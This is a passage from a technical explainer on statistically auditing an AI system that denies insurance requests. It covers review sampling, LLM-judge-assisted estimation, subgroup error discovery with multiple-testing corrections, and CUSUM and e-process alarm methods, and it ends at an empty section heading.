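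πᵢ = τ × (targeted probability) + (1 − τ) × (budget / number of cases)

With a budget of 100 reviews for 2,000 denials, uniform sampling gives each denial a 5% chance of review. If τ is 0.5, every denial has at least a 2.5% chance, so each error counts as at most 40.

### Combining human reviews with a model's judgements

A language model can reread all 2,000 denials cheaply, but it will make mistakes of its own. Prediction-powered inference uses the model's judgement on every case and corrects its average error with a random sample of human reviews:

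estimated rate = (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/m) Σ (Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ))

The first sum covers all n cases, and f(Xᵢ) is 1 if the model classifies a denial as wrongful and 0 if not. The second covers the m cases that people reviewed, and Yⱼ is their answer.

Suppose 200 of the 2,000 denials (10%) are wrongful. The model flags 260 denials (13%), including 160 of the wrongful ones. The insurer reviews 100 random denials and, by bad luck, 14 of them are wrongful. The model flagged 11 of these 14 and 5 that were not wrongful, for a total of 16, so it overestimated the rate in the sample by 2 percentage points. Subtracting this error from 13% gives a corrected estimate of 11%, which is closer to the truth than the 14% from the human reviews alone. The model helped because it flagged 16% of the sample but only 13% of all denials, which indicated that the sample contained more suspicious cases than usual.

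On average the gain is smaller. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of this estimate. For the invented model, the formula reduces the standard error from 3.0 to 2.7 percentage points, as if the insurer had reviewed 120 cases instead of 100. The PPI++ refinement multiplies the model's contribution by a factor λ, which is smaller when the model is less informative. Here the best λ is about 0.56, and it reduces the standard error to 2.3 points, equivalent to 172 reviews. In the unlucky sample above, PPI++ would have given about 12%, slightly further from the truth than the simpler formula, but PPI++ is more precise over many samples.

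Chen and colleagues tested these methods on people's choices between answers from pairs of chatbots. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted which answer people preferred, and the researchers used human choices in a random 10% of cases to correct for the models' errors. They aimed for intervals that contained the true preference rate 90% of the time. Without correction, the intervals never contained the true rate in three of the six combinations of model and chatbot pair. With PPI++, they contained it close to 90% of the time in all six combinations, and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide.

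Those intervals are no narrower than intervals calculated from the human choices alone. Each 10% sample contained only 41 to 49 choices, for which the standard formula gives an interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The models predicted human preferences poorly, so their judgements added little information. Before paying for such a system, an insurer should check on its own audited cases that the model's judgements agree with its reviewers'.

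### Letting the model choose which cases to review

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combined prediction-powered inference with targeted sampling:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) + (ξᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))]

ξᵢ is 1 if a person reviews case i and 0 otherwise. A case without a review contributes only the model's judgement. If a reviewer finds a wrongful denial that the model missed, and the case had a 2.5% chance of selection, it adds 40 errors to the total. When every case has the same chance of review, this is the same as the previous formula.

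Estimates are most precise when πᵢ is proportional to the size of the error the model is likely to make on case i. Nobody knows that size in advance, so Zrnic and Candès use the model's uncertainty instead. In their best experimental results, the method saved 80% or more of the labels a conventional sample would have required.

A model's uncertainty can be a poor guide to which cases to check. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated approval of a politician's messaging from survey data, using a model trained on few examples. Choosing people by the model's uncertainty gave less precise estimates than choosing them at random. The same problem arose when GPT-4o labelled texts and stated its confidence. It was often overconfident, so some cases had tiny selection probabilities and therefore enormous weights in the estimate. Their method estimates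 how reliable the uncertainty scores are and moves toward uniform sampling when the scores are unreliable. In their tests, it was essentially never worse than either uniform sampling or sampling by uncertainty alone, but it depends on a setting that the operator has to choose well.

In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) use the data to set how strongly the model's uncertainty affects a case's chance of review. They tested this on chest X-rays, comparing how common an enlarged heart was in patients over and under 40. Without a model, it would have taken nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels to get estimates as precise as theirs.

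More elaborate methods do not always help. Wu (2026, *Pro-Active Inference*) updated the model as labels arrived and used it to choose the next case. Across eight data sets, this nearly always beat an earlier sequential method, but comparisons with uniform sampling and ordinary prediction-powered inference showed that the extra adaptation sometimes reduced precision. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that dividing reviews unevenly among kinds of case saves the most reviews when the model predicts human ratings well for some kinds and poorly for others. An insurer that does not yet know where its model fails has little reason to start with anything but random samples from each branch.

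### Deciding when to buy labels

An operator also has to decide how often to audit. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2021), in *MLDEMON*, studied this as a trade-off between the cost of expert labels and the error in the operator's estimate of accuracy. They compared three policies:

- Periodic Querying requests a batch of labels at fixed intervals.
- Request-and-Reverify, an earlier method, requests labels only when the inputs or the model's confidence scores look unusual.
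- MLDemon requests labels more often when the data look unusual, but never stops requesting them entirely.

Ginart and colleagues tested the policies on eight streams of data, including emails, weather records and photographs of faces. On a score combining accuracy and the number of labels used, MLDemon was best in 19 of 24 comparisons and at most 18% worse than the best policy in the other five. Request-and-Reverify was on average 62% worse than the best policy. It can fail completely when the correct answers change but the inputs do not, because nothing prompts it to request a label. This kind of change occurred when the insurer dropped its physiotherapy requirement.

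They also proved that, in the worst case, the number of labels needed grows with Δ/ε³, where Δ is the fastest rate at which the data can change and ε is the acceptable error in estimated accuracy. Halving ε therefore requires about eight times as many labels. The analysis assumes that experts answer instantly and are always right. The guarantee is useful only if changes are gradual, but a new coverage rule can take effect overnight.

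Auditing too little can even increase the total work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulates a rule that lets software decide transactions alone only after random audits have shown that its errors are acceptably rare. On one data set, with labels arriving three periods late, the total share of transactions that people had to review changed as follows:

| Share of automated decisions audited | Total share reviewed by people |
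|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At a 5% audit rate, the audits took longer to provide enough evidence, so people had to decide more transactions themselves. On two other data sets, people had to review nearly everything when audit rates were low.

Some audits are meant to correct errors before they take effect. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) examines how to keep the share of uncorrected errors below a target with as few reviews as possible, even if the cases change unpredictably. An insurer could use such a method to hold doubtful denials until someone has checked them. The guarantee that uncorrected errors stay below the target assumes that the reviewer catches every error in the cases reviewed.

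### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers sometimes miss errors and sometimes object to correct decisions. Suppose they recognise 90% of wrong decisions and mistakenly object to 5% of right ones. If 10% of denials are wrong, they would report an error rate of 13.5%. If 2% of approvals are wrong, they would report 6.7%, mostly because they would mistakenly object to some of the many correct approvals.

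If the insurer knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can use the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For approvals, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 2%, as it should. But if the insurer believed that specificity was 94% instead of 95%, the result would be 0.8%. When errors are rare, a small mistake about the reviewers' accuracy causes a large relative error in the corrected rate.

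Reviewers who can see the system's answer may defer to it. If they let half of the wrongful denials stand for this reason, an audit of 100 denials would find about 5 errors instead of 10. The insurer should therefore blind reviewers by hiding the system's decision, score and explanation. It should also mix approvals with denials so that reviewers can't guess the decision from the pile a case came from. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes a blind audit of AI labels for legally regulated data in research on decision-tree models. A human reviewer checked 1,000 of 19,405 publications without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. After the audit, the researchers multiplied one of the AI's main counts by 0.415.

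Double review gives each case to two people who work independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The share of cases on which they agree can look better than it is. Imagine that two reviewers each consider 10 of 100 denials wrongful, but agree on only 6 of them. They agree on 92 cases in total. Yet if each had picked 10 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

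κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low κ may mean that the reviewers need training, or that the coverage rule is too vague to apply consistently.

Neither blinding nor double review helps when reviewers and the system share a mistake. If the insurer's reviewers also believe that patients need six weeks of physiotherapy, they will uphold all 90 wrongful denials made under the faulty code. The audit will then estimate wrongful denials at about 5.5% instead of 10%, and kappa may be close to 1. Prediction-powered inference has the same bias, because it corrects the model only toward the reviewers' answers.

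The insurer can look for shared mistakes by giving some cases to outside reviewers, or by slipping in cases that an external body has already decided. It can also compare audit results with later appeals. If outside judges keep overturning denials the auditors upheld, the auditors are probably applying the wrong rule.

### Rereading the file or observing the outcome

A reviewer who rereads a file can tell whether the decision followed from its documents, but the documents may be wrong. In Georgia, O'Rourke reports, the state's record of past wages was correct for only half of the paid unemployment claims the audit examined. A worker whose employer underreported wages would look ineligible, and a reviewer who relied on the file would uphold the denial.

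The unemployment audit therefore has investigators contact workers, employers and others. This is slower, and it works less well for denials. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, investigators completed about 98% of cases but did not interview the worker in 56% of monetary denials, compared with 19% of payments. Investigators also examine only the original reason for a denial, so they may find it wrong without establishing whether the worker qualified overall.

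Even complete and accurate records can't show what would have happened after a different decision. An operator has to override the system in some randomly chosen cases to find out. Suppose an emergency department gives 1,000 patients a low priority but sends a random 50 of them straight to a doctor. If two of the 50 need urgent care, each represents 20 patients, so the department would estimate that 40 of the 1,000 were urgent, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 137.

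Measuring the harm done by waiting takes far more overrides. If 3% of patients deteriorate when they wait and 1% when a doctor sees them at once, the department should expect 1.5 cases among 50 patients who wait and 0.5 among 50 seen at once, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

The ethics of such an experiment depend mainly on what the override does to the person. Examining a low-priority patient early is usually easy to justify if it does not delay someone sicker, but making an apparently urgent patient wait is not. Approving a randomly chosen request that was denied is often acceptable if it is for a scan, but an unnecessary operation could injure the patient. For IT tickets, an override normally causes only some delay, so a help desk can send a small share of them to a different team, excluding outages and security incidents.

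Overrides are easiest to defend close to the system's threshold, where nobody has a strong reason to prefer either decision. If overrides are limited to these borderline cases, the results won't cover errors the system makes with high confidence. In medicine, an independent ethics committee should approve the plan in advance, decide whether patients must consent, and set the level of harm at which the experiment stops. Where an override would be too dangerous, the operator can collect more information without changing the decision, for example by telephoning low-priority patients the next day.

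## Finding the kind of case that is misclassified

An audit gives the insurer a list of wrong decisions. To find out whether they have something in common, the insurer has to compare error rates between kinds of case. After four weeks of reviewing 100 random denials a week, the invented insurer has found 40 wrongful ones among the 400.

| Audited denials | Cases | Wrongful | Error rate | 95% interval |
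|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty procedure code | 24 | 18 | 75% | 53% to 90% |
| All other codes | 376 | 22 | 5.9% | 4% to 9% |

If the code made no difference, about 2.4 of the 40 errors would fall among its 24 cases. The probability that chance alone would put 18 or more there is less than one in 100 trillion by Fisher's exact test. The interval for the code is wide because it is based on only 24 cases, but its lower end is about six times the upper end for the other codes.

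*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to decide whether a group deserves attention. Coverage is the share of all errors that fall in the group, here 18 of 40, or 45%. The error ratio is the number of wrong decisions in the group divided by the number of right ones, here 18 / 6 = 3. A group such as "requests with attached notes" might cover every error but have a very low error ratio. A group with a single wrong decision might have a high error ratio but very low coverage.

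The errors on the list also have to be real. When Mo and colleagues tested their warranty claims model on 1,500 cases, an AI judge gave 81 answers a low score. People read those 81 answers and found that many were correct but used different words or a different level of detail. The real errors were of several types, none of them dominant, so a search for one common cause would have found nothing.

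### Ways to search for groups

The simplest approach is to define groups of cases in advance, for instance by procedure code, hospital, document type or the language of the doctor's notes. This keeps the number of comparisons small, but it finds only problems that somebody thought to look for.

Software can search more widely. Slice Finder (2019) looks for combinations of recorded features with high error rates, such as one procedure code on requests sent by fax. SliceLine (2021) made such searches practical on larger data sets. Neither can find a pattern that depends on information missing from those features. If the insurer records physiotherapy only in the text of doctors' notes, a search of its database fields will not reveal that the wrongful denials all involve patients who had none.

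Clustering can find groups of misclassified cases by using representations that a model has learned. Domino (2022) converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists, and then groups similar images that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. A person or another model then has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

Newer methods give that job to a language model. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) has the model analyse one error at a time, compare it with the error types found so far, and add a new type if none fits. *ProbeLLM* (2026) first clusters the failures, then has a language model describe each cluster by contrasting it with similar cases that the tested model got right. Without that contrast, a model that reads 18 wrongful denials might report that they all concern back pain, even if the correct denials do too.

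A description can also be too broad. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label the skill each test question requires, then arranges the labels in a tree from general to specific. It reports a branch as a weakness only if the tested model also does poorly on every sufficiently large sub-branch. At the invented insurer, if one code caused all the errors, this rule would reject the description "orthopaedic requests" and the search would continue down to that code.

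### How well the methods recover known groups

Researchers test these methods on data where they already know the error groups. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) used four such image collections, with error groups such as land birds photographed over water. They matched each known group to the most similar group a method had found, then counted how many of the found group's ten most typical images belonged to the known group. The table gives the average share of those ten images that did, for one type of image model.

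| Images | Domino | HiBug2 | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 62% | 25% | 0% | 83% |
| Faces | 64% | 40% | 10% | 84% |
| Cats and dogs | 86% | 50% | 13% | 91% |
| Pairs of digits | 41% | 50% | 5% | 100% |

Judging a method by the ten most typical images in each group can make it look better than it is. Only 24% of all the images in Domino's matched groups for birds belonged to the known error groups, compared with 76% for CB-SLICE. Konforti and colleagues think CB-SLICE probably has an advantage because it groups only the errors. CB-SLICE also needs a model trained on images that people have labelled with features such as size and background. The researchers could pick out the best match because they already knew the error groups, whereas an operator would have to investigate every group.

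Stringham and colleagues tested methods for finding patterns in the mistakes language models make on mathematics problems and exam questions. They knew from the subject labels which topics each model often got wrong. The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. Another language model then rated how well the descriptions matched the known topics, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Across seven tests, the simple prompt scored between 2.9 and 4.5, and a more elaborate clustering method, IntegrAI, scored between 2.4 and 3.1. The prompt did better in five tests, did worse in one, and tied in the other.

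Descriptions rated 4 were generally detailed enough to use, while those rated 3 often left out something important. The ratings measure only whether a method found the known topics, not how many false descriptions it also produced. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model may do better. The results suggest that an insurer should try a plain prompt before building a clustering system, and should treat any descriptions it produces as unconfirmed.

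### The price of searching

The test of the faulty code would be valid if the insurer had suspected that code from the start. But a search picks out the worst of many groups, which may look bad only by chance. Suppose the insurer compares 200 overlapping groups, each with ten audited cases and a true error rate of 10%. Each group has about a 1.3% chance of containing four or more errors, so the insurer should expect two or three groups with an apparent error rate of at least 40%.

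The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cutoff by the number of tests. With 200 groups, a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the group were no different) must be below 0.00025. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported groups that are false. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps:

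1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k/m) × α, where α is the acceptable false discovery rate.
3. Report the first k groups.

Suppose the insurer's five smallest p-values are 0.000001, 0.0003, 0.0006, 0.003 and 0.004. With α = 10%, the cutoffs are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and 0.0025, so the insurer reports three groups, provided no later p-value meets its cutoff. With Bonferroni, it would report only the first. The guarantee can fail when tests depend on each other in certain ways, as they may when groups overlap. *SubROC* (2025) therefore uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which allows any kind of dependence. For 200 groups, its cutoffs are about one-sixth as large, so the insurer would report only the first group.

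The other safeguard is to confirm a pattern on cases that played no part in finding it. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, did this with Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 115 questions from a reading benchmark. In the first half of the data, 20 of 34 question properties were associated with a difference in error rates of at least 10 percentage points. Only one of the 20 passed an uncorrected test at the 5% level, and none passed after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In the second half, the difference for that property shrank from 36 points to 5.

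Repantis and colleagues also measured how often a search selects a property when there is nothing to find. They shuffled the errors at random and tested 41 properties. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction selected at least one property in 4.6% of trials, and confirmation on the second half cut this to 1.4%. Their own method, which sets its cutoff by comparing real properties with 100 shuffled ones, selected at least one in 23% of trials before confirmation and 8.5% after, so an insurer has little reason to prefer it.

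The same approach works for descriptions written by a language model. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) has one model describe how two sets of texts differ. A second model then scores how well new texts fit the description, without being shown which set each text came from. The method keeps a description only if the scores separate the two sets after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. An insurer could use wrongful and correct denials as the two sets.

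When nobody has recorded the property in question, people have to decide which cases have it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces this work by having a person label only selected cases, such as those where a classifier is least certain whether they belong to the suspected group.

### The smallest group an audit can detect

A real pattern may be too small for the audit to detect. The table assumes that the insurer tests 200 groups with the Bonferroni cutoff and wants an 80% chance of detecting the group, and that 10% of other denials are wrong.

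| True error rate in the group | Audited cases needed | Share of all denials the group must make up in an audit of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 21 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 230 | 58% |

The faulty code makes up 6% of denials, so the audit finds it easily. A group with three audited cases could never pass the test, even if all three decisions were wrong. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates similar limits for differences in how often groups receive a negative decision.

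Requiring confirmation makes detection harder. Repantis and colleagues simulated an audit of 160 cases with ten candidate properties, one of which raised the error rate. When it raised the rate by 15 percentage points, their method confirmed it in only 8.7% of trials. The difference had to be about 36 or 37 points for the method to confirm it in 80% of trials. An insurer that finds no pattern in a small audit has therefore ruled out only very large differences in error rate.

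A plain random sample must be large to include enough cases from a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) points out that if a group makes up 1% of cases, the audit must be 100 times as large as the sample needed from that group. To get nine cases of a code that accounts for 1% of denials, the insurer would have to review about 900 denials. If it already suspects the code, it can draw nine denials from that code directly.

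An overseer may only need to know whether the AI performs badly on any sizeable group. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests whether accuracy is below a required level in at least one group above a minimum size, without having to identify the group or estimate its accuracy. A regulator could use such a result to demand an investigation, but the insurer would still have to find the group to fix the problem.

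### A worse system or a different mix of cases

If the share of wrongful denials rises, the system has not necessarily become worse. Precision, the share of denials that are right, depends on how many requests break the rules in the first place:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)(1 − s))

Here π is the share of requests that break the rules, r is recall (the share of rule-breaking requests the system catches) and s is specificity (the share of valid requests it approves). At the invented insurer, π is 19.6%, r is 91.8% and s is 97.5%, which gives a precision of 90%. If doctors learn the rules and π falls to 10% while r and s stay the same, precision drops to about 80%, so about one denial in five is wrongful.

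Recall and specificity stay the same in this example because each is calculated within one kind of request. They can still change if the mix within that kind changes. If the faulty code's share of requests doubled, specificity would fall to about 96.5%, even though the system treated each request as before.

Prati and de Faria built a monitor on these two measures. It updates its estimate of recall only when a label shows that a case was positive, and its estimate of specificity only when a label shows that a case was negative. It then adds up the squared changes from a reference period, each divided by its variance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. They set the threshold by simulation so that 5% of runs without any change would produce a false alarm.

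In simulations, changes in the base rate caused essentially no extra false alarms from the new monitor. For an older detector that tracks the overall error rate, they raised the share of runs with false alarms by up to 70 percentage points, because the classifier made one kind of error more often than the other. The new monitor detected a sudden 20-point drop in specificity in 86% of runs and a 20-point drop in recall in 53%. How often it detected a fall in recall depended on the number of positive cases after the change, rising from 19% of runs with about 25 cases to 85% with about 250.

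The monitor did worse on real data. On electricity and airline records in their original order, it raised false alarms in most runs, largely because the data were already drifting. Raising the threshold enough to prevent these alarms left the monitor almost unable to detect the fault the researchers had added. A 20-point drop is also far larger than the one at the invented insurer, where the outdated physiotherapy rule lowered specificity by only about one point. The insurer would have to monitor individual codes to notice a drop that small.

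Prati and de Faria also offer a way to explain a change in a measure after it has happened. They calculate how sensitive the measure is to π, r and s halfway between the old and new values, then multiply each sensitivity by the change in that quantity. Suppose π falls from 19.6% to 15% and specificity falls from 97.5% to 97%. Precision then drops by 5.6 points, from 90% to 84.4%. The method attributes about 3.5 points of the drop to the smaller share of rule-breaking requests and 2.0 to the lower specificity. The remainder is approximation error, which grows with the size of the change, so the operator should split a large change into smaller steps and add up the results.

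With a medium-length memory, the method correctly attributed 93% of alarms caused by a change in base rates and 86% of those caused by a worse classifier. Those tests used simulated data with two possible answers. They also used a fixed classifier, independent errors and a label for every case, none of which is guaranteed for an insurer whose labels are late and selective.

Ticket routing involves many possible teams, so the specificity for one team can change merely because tickets for the other teams become more or less common. Prati and de Faria recommend recording, separately for each team, where the system sends the tickets that belong to that team.

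### From a pattern to its cause

A confirmed pattern does not establish the cause of the errors, because the procedure code may be a proxy for something else. If 20 of the 24 audited cases came from one hospital, the insurer could not tell whether the problem was the code or the hospital without reviewing the same code at other hospitals and other codes at that hospital. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) likewise treats its audits of clinical models as a way to decide where to investigate, not as proof that a model is biased or unsafe.

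When performance has changed over time or between sites, software can narrow the search. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) first test whether performance has become much worse for any sufficiently large group, and whether covariate drift or concept drift is responsible. They then test which variables could account for the change. A variable remains a candidate unless the data rule it out, so a small data set may leave many for an expert to check.

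The insurer can also change one thing about a request and run it through the system again. For comparison, it should do this with the 6 correct denials under the code as well as the 18 wrongful ones.

| Possible cause | What the cases look like | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated rule | Errors begin on the date a rule changed, and the denials cite the old requirement | Apply the current rule and see whether the wrongful denials become approvals |
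| Missing document type | The evidence is in a file the system never receives, such as a scanned report | Add the report's text to the request and run it again |
| Language or population the system handles badly | Similar requests get different decisions depending on the language of the notes or the kind of patient | Translate the notes without changing the facts; for a population, compare patients with equivalent evidence |
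| Wrong training label | Past requests of this kind appear in the training data as correct denials | Have reviewers decide a sample of those requests again, then retrain on the corrected labels |

More than one cause may apply. If the insurer retrained its system on decisions made under the old rule, updating the rule text would not correct the training labels.

Konforti and colleagues distinguish two faults that look the same in the model's answers. Their model first identifies features and then uses them to choose an answer, so they can see which step went wrong. In one group of errors, the model misread the digit 3 as a 2. In another, it recognised every feature correctly but still gave the wrong answer because the combination was rare in training. Only about 1.5% of the men in one set of photographs had blond hair and no "big nose" label, compared with 22% of the women. The first fault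 calls for more examples of the misread feature, and the second for more examples of the rare combination.

Before using a repair, the insurer should run it on all 24 audited cases and a sample of other requests. A repair that approved every request under the faulty code would eliminate 90 wrongful denials a week but also approve 30 requests that break the rules.

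## Deciding when to raise an alarm

An insurer that audits its system every week has to decide whether a bad week is due to chance or to a real change. Suppose it reviews 100 random denials a week, and 10% of denials are normally wrongful. If it raises an alarm whenever reviewers find 16 or more wrongful denials, the chance of a false alarm in a normal week is 4%. Over a year of normal weeks, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.96⁵², or 88%.

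Testing the accumulated total each week does not solve the problem because, as Solozobov notes, an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. If the insurer recalculates the interval every week and acts as soon as it excludes 10%, it will eventually act even if nothing has changed.

A weekly test also uses only that week's data. Fourteen wrongful denials in each of four consecutive weeks would never trigger the alarm, although chance alone would produce a four-week total that high less than 1% of the time.

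### The CUSUM chart

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, carries evidence over from one case to the next. The insurer chooses the normal error rate, p₀, and a higher rate that it wants to detect quickly, p₁. It then follows these steps:

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. For each audited denial, add ln(p₁/p₀) if it was wrongful, or ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it was correct. This log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the higher rate explains the result.
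3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the total passes a threshold h, raise an alarm.

To detect a rise in wrongful denials from 10% to 20%, a running total adds 0.693 for each wrongful denial and subtracts 0.118 for each correct one, resetting to zero whenever it would go negative. In a normal week of 100 denials, 10 wrongful ones add 6.9 and 90 correct ones subtract 10.6, so the total stays near zero. In a week with 20 wrongful denials, the total rises by about 4.4. Because of the reset, a long good period cannot offset a later deterioration.

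The total rises by an average of 0.0444 per case at the higher rate and falls by 0.0367 at the normal one, ignoring resets. With a threshold of 6, the standard approximation gives:

cases until detection = (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) / 0.0444 ≈ 113

cases between false alarms = (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0367 ≈ 10,800

At 100 audits a week, the insurer would detect the change in just over a week and have a false alarm about once every two years. The approximation ignores how far the total overshoots the threshold. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (Pepelyshev and Polunchenko, 2015) gives formulas that correct for this. With these corrections, the estimates are about 120 cases until detection and roughly 15,000 between false alarms.

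According to *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022), no other method has a shorter worst-case delay for the same frequency of false alarms. But this holds only if the insurer has specified both error rates correctly. If wrongful denials rose to 15% instead of 20%, the chart would need about 365 cases to detect the change.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, studied a chart that averaged 29,249 items between false alarms when defects were independent. With a correlation of only 0.1 between consecutive items, the average fell to 12,661. Appeals that arrive in batches could also make false alarms more frequent.

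The insurer can run a separate chart for each procedure code. A chart designed to detect a rise from 10% to 75% in the share of a code's denials that are wrongful adds 2.01 for each wrongful denial and subtracts 1.28 for each correct one, so three wrongful denials in a row are enough to pass the threshold of 6. Running 200 such charts would make false alarms far more frequent, but the insurer can compensate by raising each threshold by ln 200, or 5.3, because the time between false alarms grows roughly in proportion to eʰ, where h is the threshold. The faulty code has about six audited denials a week, so its chart would still raise an alarm in about a week and a half.

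### What it costs to wait for outcomes

A rise from 10% to 20% means 200 extra wrongful denials a week. The table shows how many of these would occur before a CUSUM chart with a threshold of 6 raised an alarm, assuming reviewers finish immediately. If they take a week, the figure in each audit row increases by 200.

| Source of evidence | Weeks until alarm | Extra wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|
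| 25 audits a week | 4.5 | 900 |
| 50 audits a week | 2.3 | 450 |
| 100 audits a week | 1.1 | 230 |
| 200 audits a week | 0.6 | 110 |
| The same evidence as 100 audits a week, from appeals 12 weeks later | 13.1 | 2,630 |

Auditing 100 denials a week therefore prevents about 2,400 wrongful denials compared with waiting for appeals. If a change this large happens once every two years, the insurer pays for 10,400 reviews per change, or about four for each wrongful denial prevented. Doubling the audits to 200 a week would add another 10,400 reviews but prevent only about 110 more wrongful denials.

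The insurer does not need to wait 12 weeks to use its appeals. By the maturity curve described earlier, it normally knows four weeks after the decision that about 2% of denials were wrongful. The change would double this to 4%. A chart of all four-week-old denials would need about 630 denials to detect the difference, less than a third of one week's total, so it would raise an alarm a little over four weeks after the change. However, faster appeals would also raise this percentage, so the insurer should respond to an alarm by auditing more denials.

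Infrequent audits add another delay. If the insurer reviewed 400 denials every four weeks, a change just after one audit could cause 800 extra wrongful denials before the next. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proves that when labels are scarce, any rule that schedules audits using only earlier audit results must spend time both waiting for the next label and collecting enough evidence.

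Cao lets unusual inputs trigger extra audits but never an alarm. In a test using US census survey data, the inputs to a model built for California changed in similar ways when it was applied to Washington, DC, and South Dakota. Its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao also keeps a second audit schedule that does not depend on the inputs, in case the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. However, a harmless change in inputs can make the system request nearly every label.

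### Adjusting for harder cases

The error rate can rise because the system receives harder cases. A risk-adjusted chart therefore compares each result with the error probability expected for that kind of case. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual formula, which Stefan Steiner and others developed for surgery. If p is the expected probability of an error and R is the factor by which the odds of an error increase in the shift the chart should detect, an error adds ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp) to the chart's running total, and a correct decision subtracts ln(1 − p + Rp).

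For a doubling of the odds, the steps are:

| Expected error probability | An error adds | A correct decision subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.644 | 0.049 |
| 50% | 0.288 | 0.405 |

An unexpected error therefore counts for more than one in a kind of case where errors are common.

Cordier and colleagues applied the method to 45 surgeons in Lyon, using each patient's age, illnesses and type of operation to predict complications. When the chart raises an alarm, it marks the stretch of operations since the total was last zero and counts how many more complications occurred than expected. An insurer could use the start of that stretch to estimate when a fault began. Steiner and Woodall's simulations in *Debate* (2016) showed that risk-adjusted CUSUM charts detected changes better than a running total of observed minus expected events, in which good runs can hide bad ones.

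Risk adjustment can also hide a fault. If the insurer's risk model predicts that 75% of denials under the faulty code will be wrongful, that rate will count as normal on the chart. If requests under the code then double, the chart may not raise an alarm even though about 85 more patients a week receive wrongful denials. The insurer should therefore run an unadjusted chart as well.

### Tests that allow constant checking

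A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm. An e-process can limit the chance that this ever happens, however often the insurer checks. It works like a series of bets against the claim that at most 10% of denials are wrongful. The insurer starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it by 2 for each wrongful denial and by 0.889 for each correct one. This is the same calculation as the CUSUM's, without the logarithm or the reset.

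If 10% of denials are wrongful, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1, so the insurer cannot expect to make money. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 1 in 20, or 5%. The test assumes each audited denial has at most a 10% chance of being wrongful, given the earlier results, but it does not require the cases to be independent.

If the rate is 20% from the start, the insurer needs about 70 cases to reach 20 units. If the rate changes to 20% only after ten normal weeks, the insurer will already have lost nearly all its money and will typically need about 900 cases to detect the change. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which Pepelyshev and Polunchenko recommend for continuous surveillance, avoids this by adding a new unit before every case. If the alarm is set at A units, the procedure averages at least A cases between false alarms, but it no longer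 limits the chance of ever having one.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate. If the insurer has found 40 wrongful denials in 400 audits, an ordinary interval runs from about 7% to 13%, while one standard confidence sequence gives 5.5% to 16%. The extra width lets the insurer stop at any time. This version assumes a constant error rate, so the insurer has to restart it to track changes in the rate.

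### Conformal test martingales

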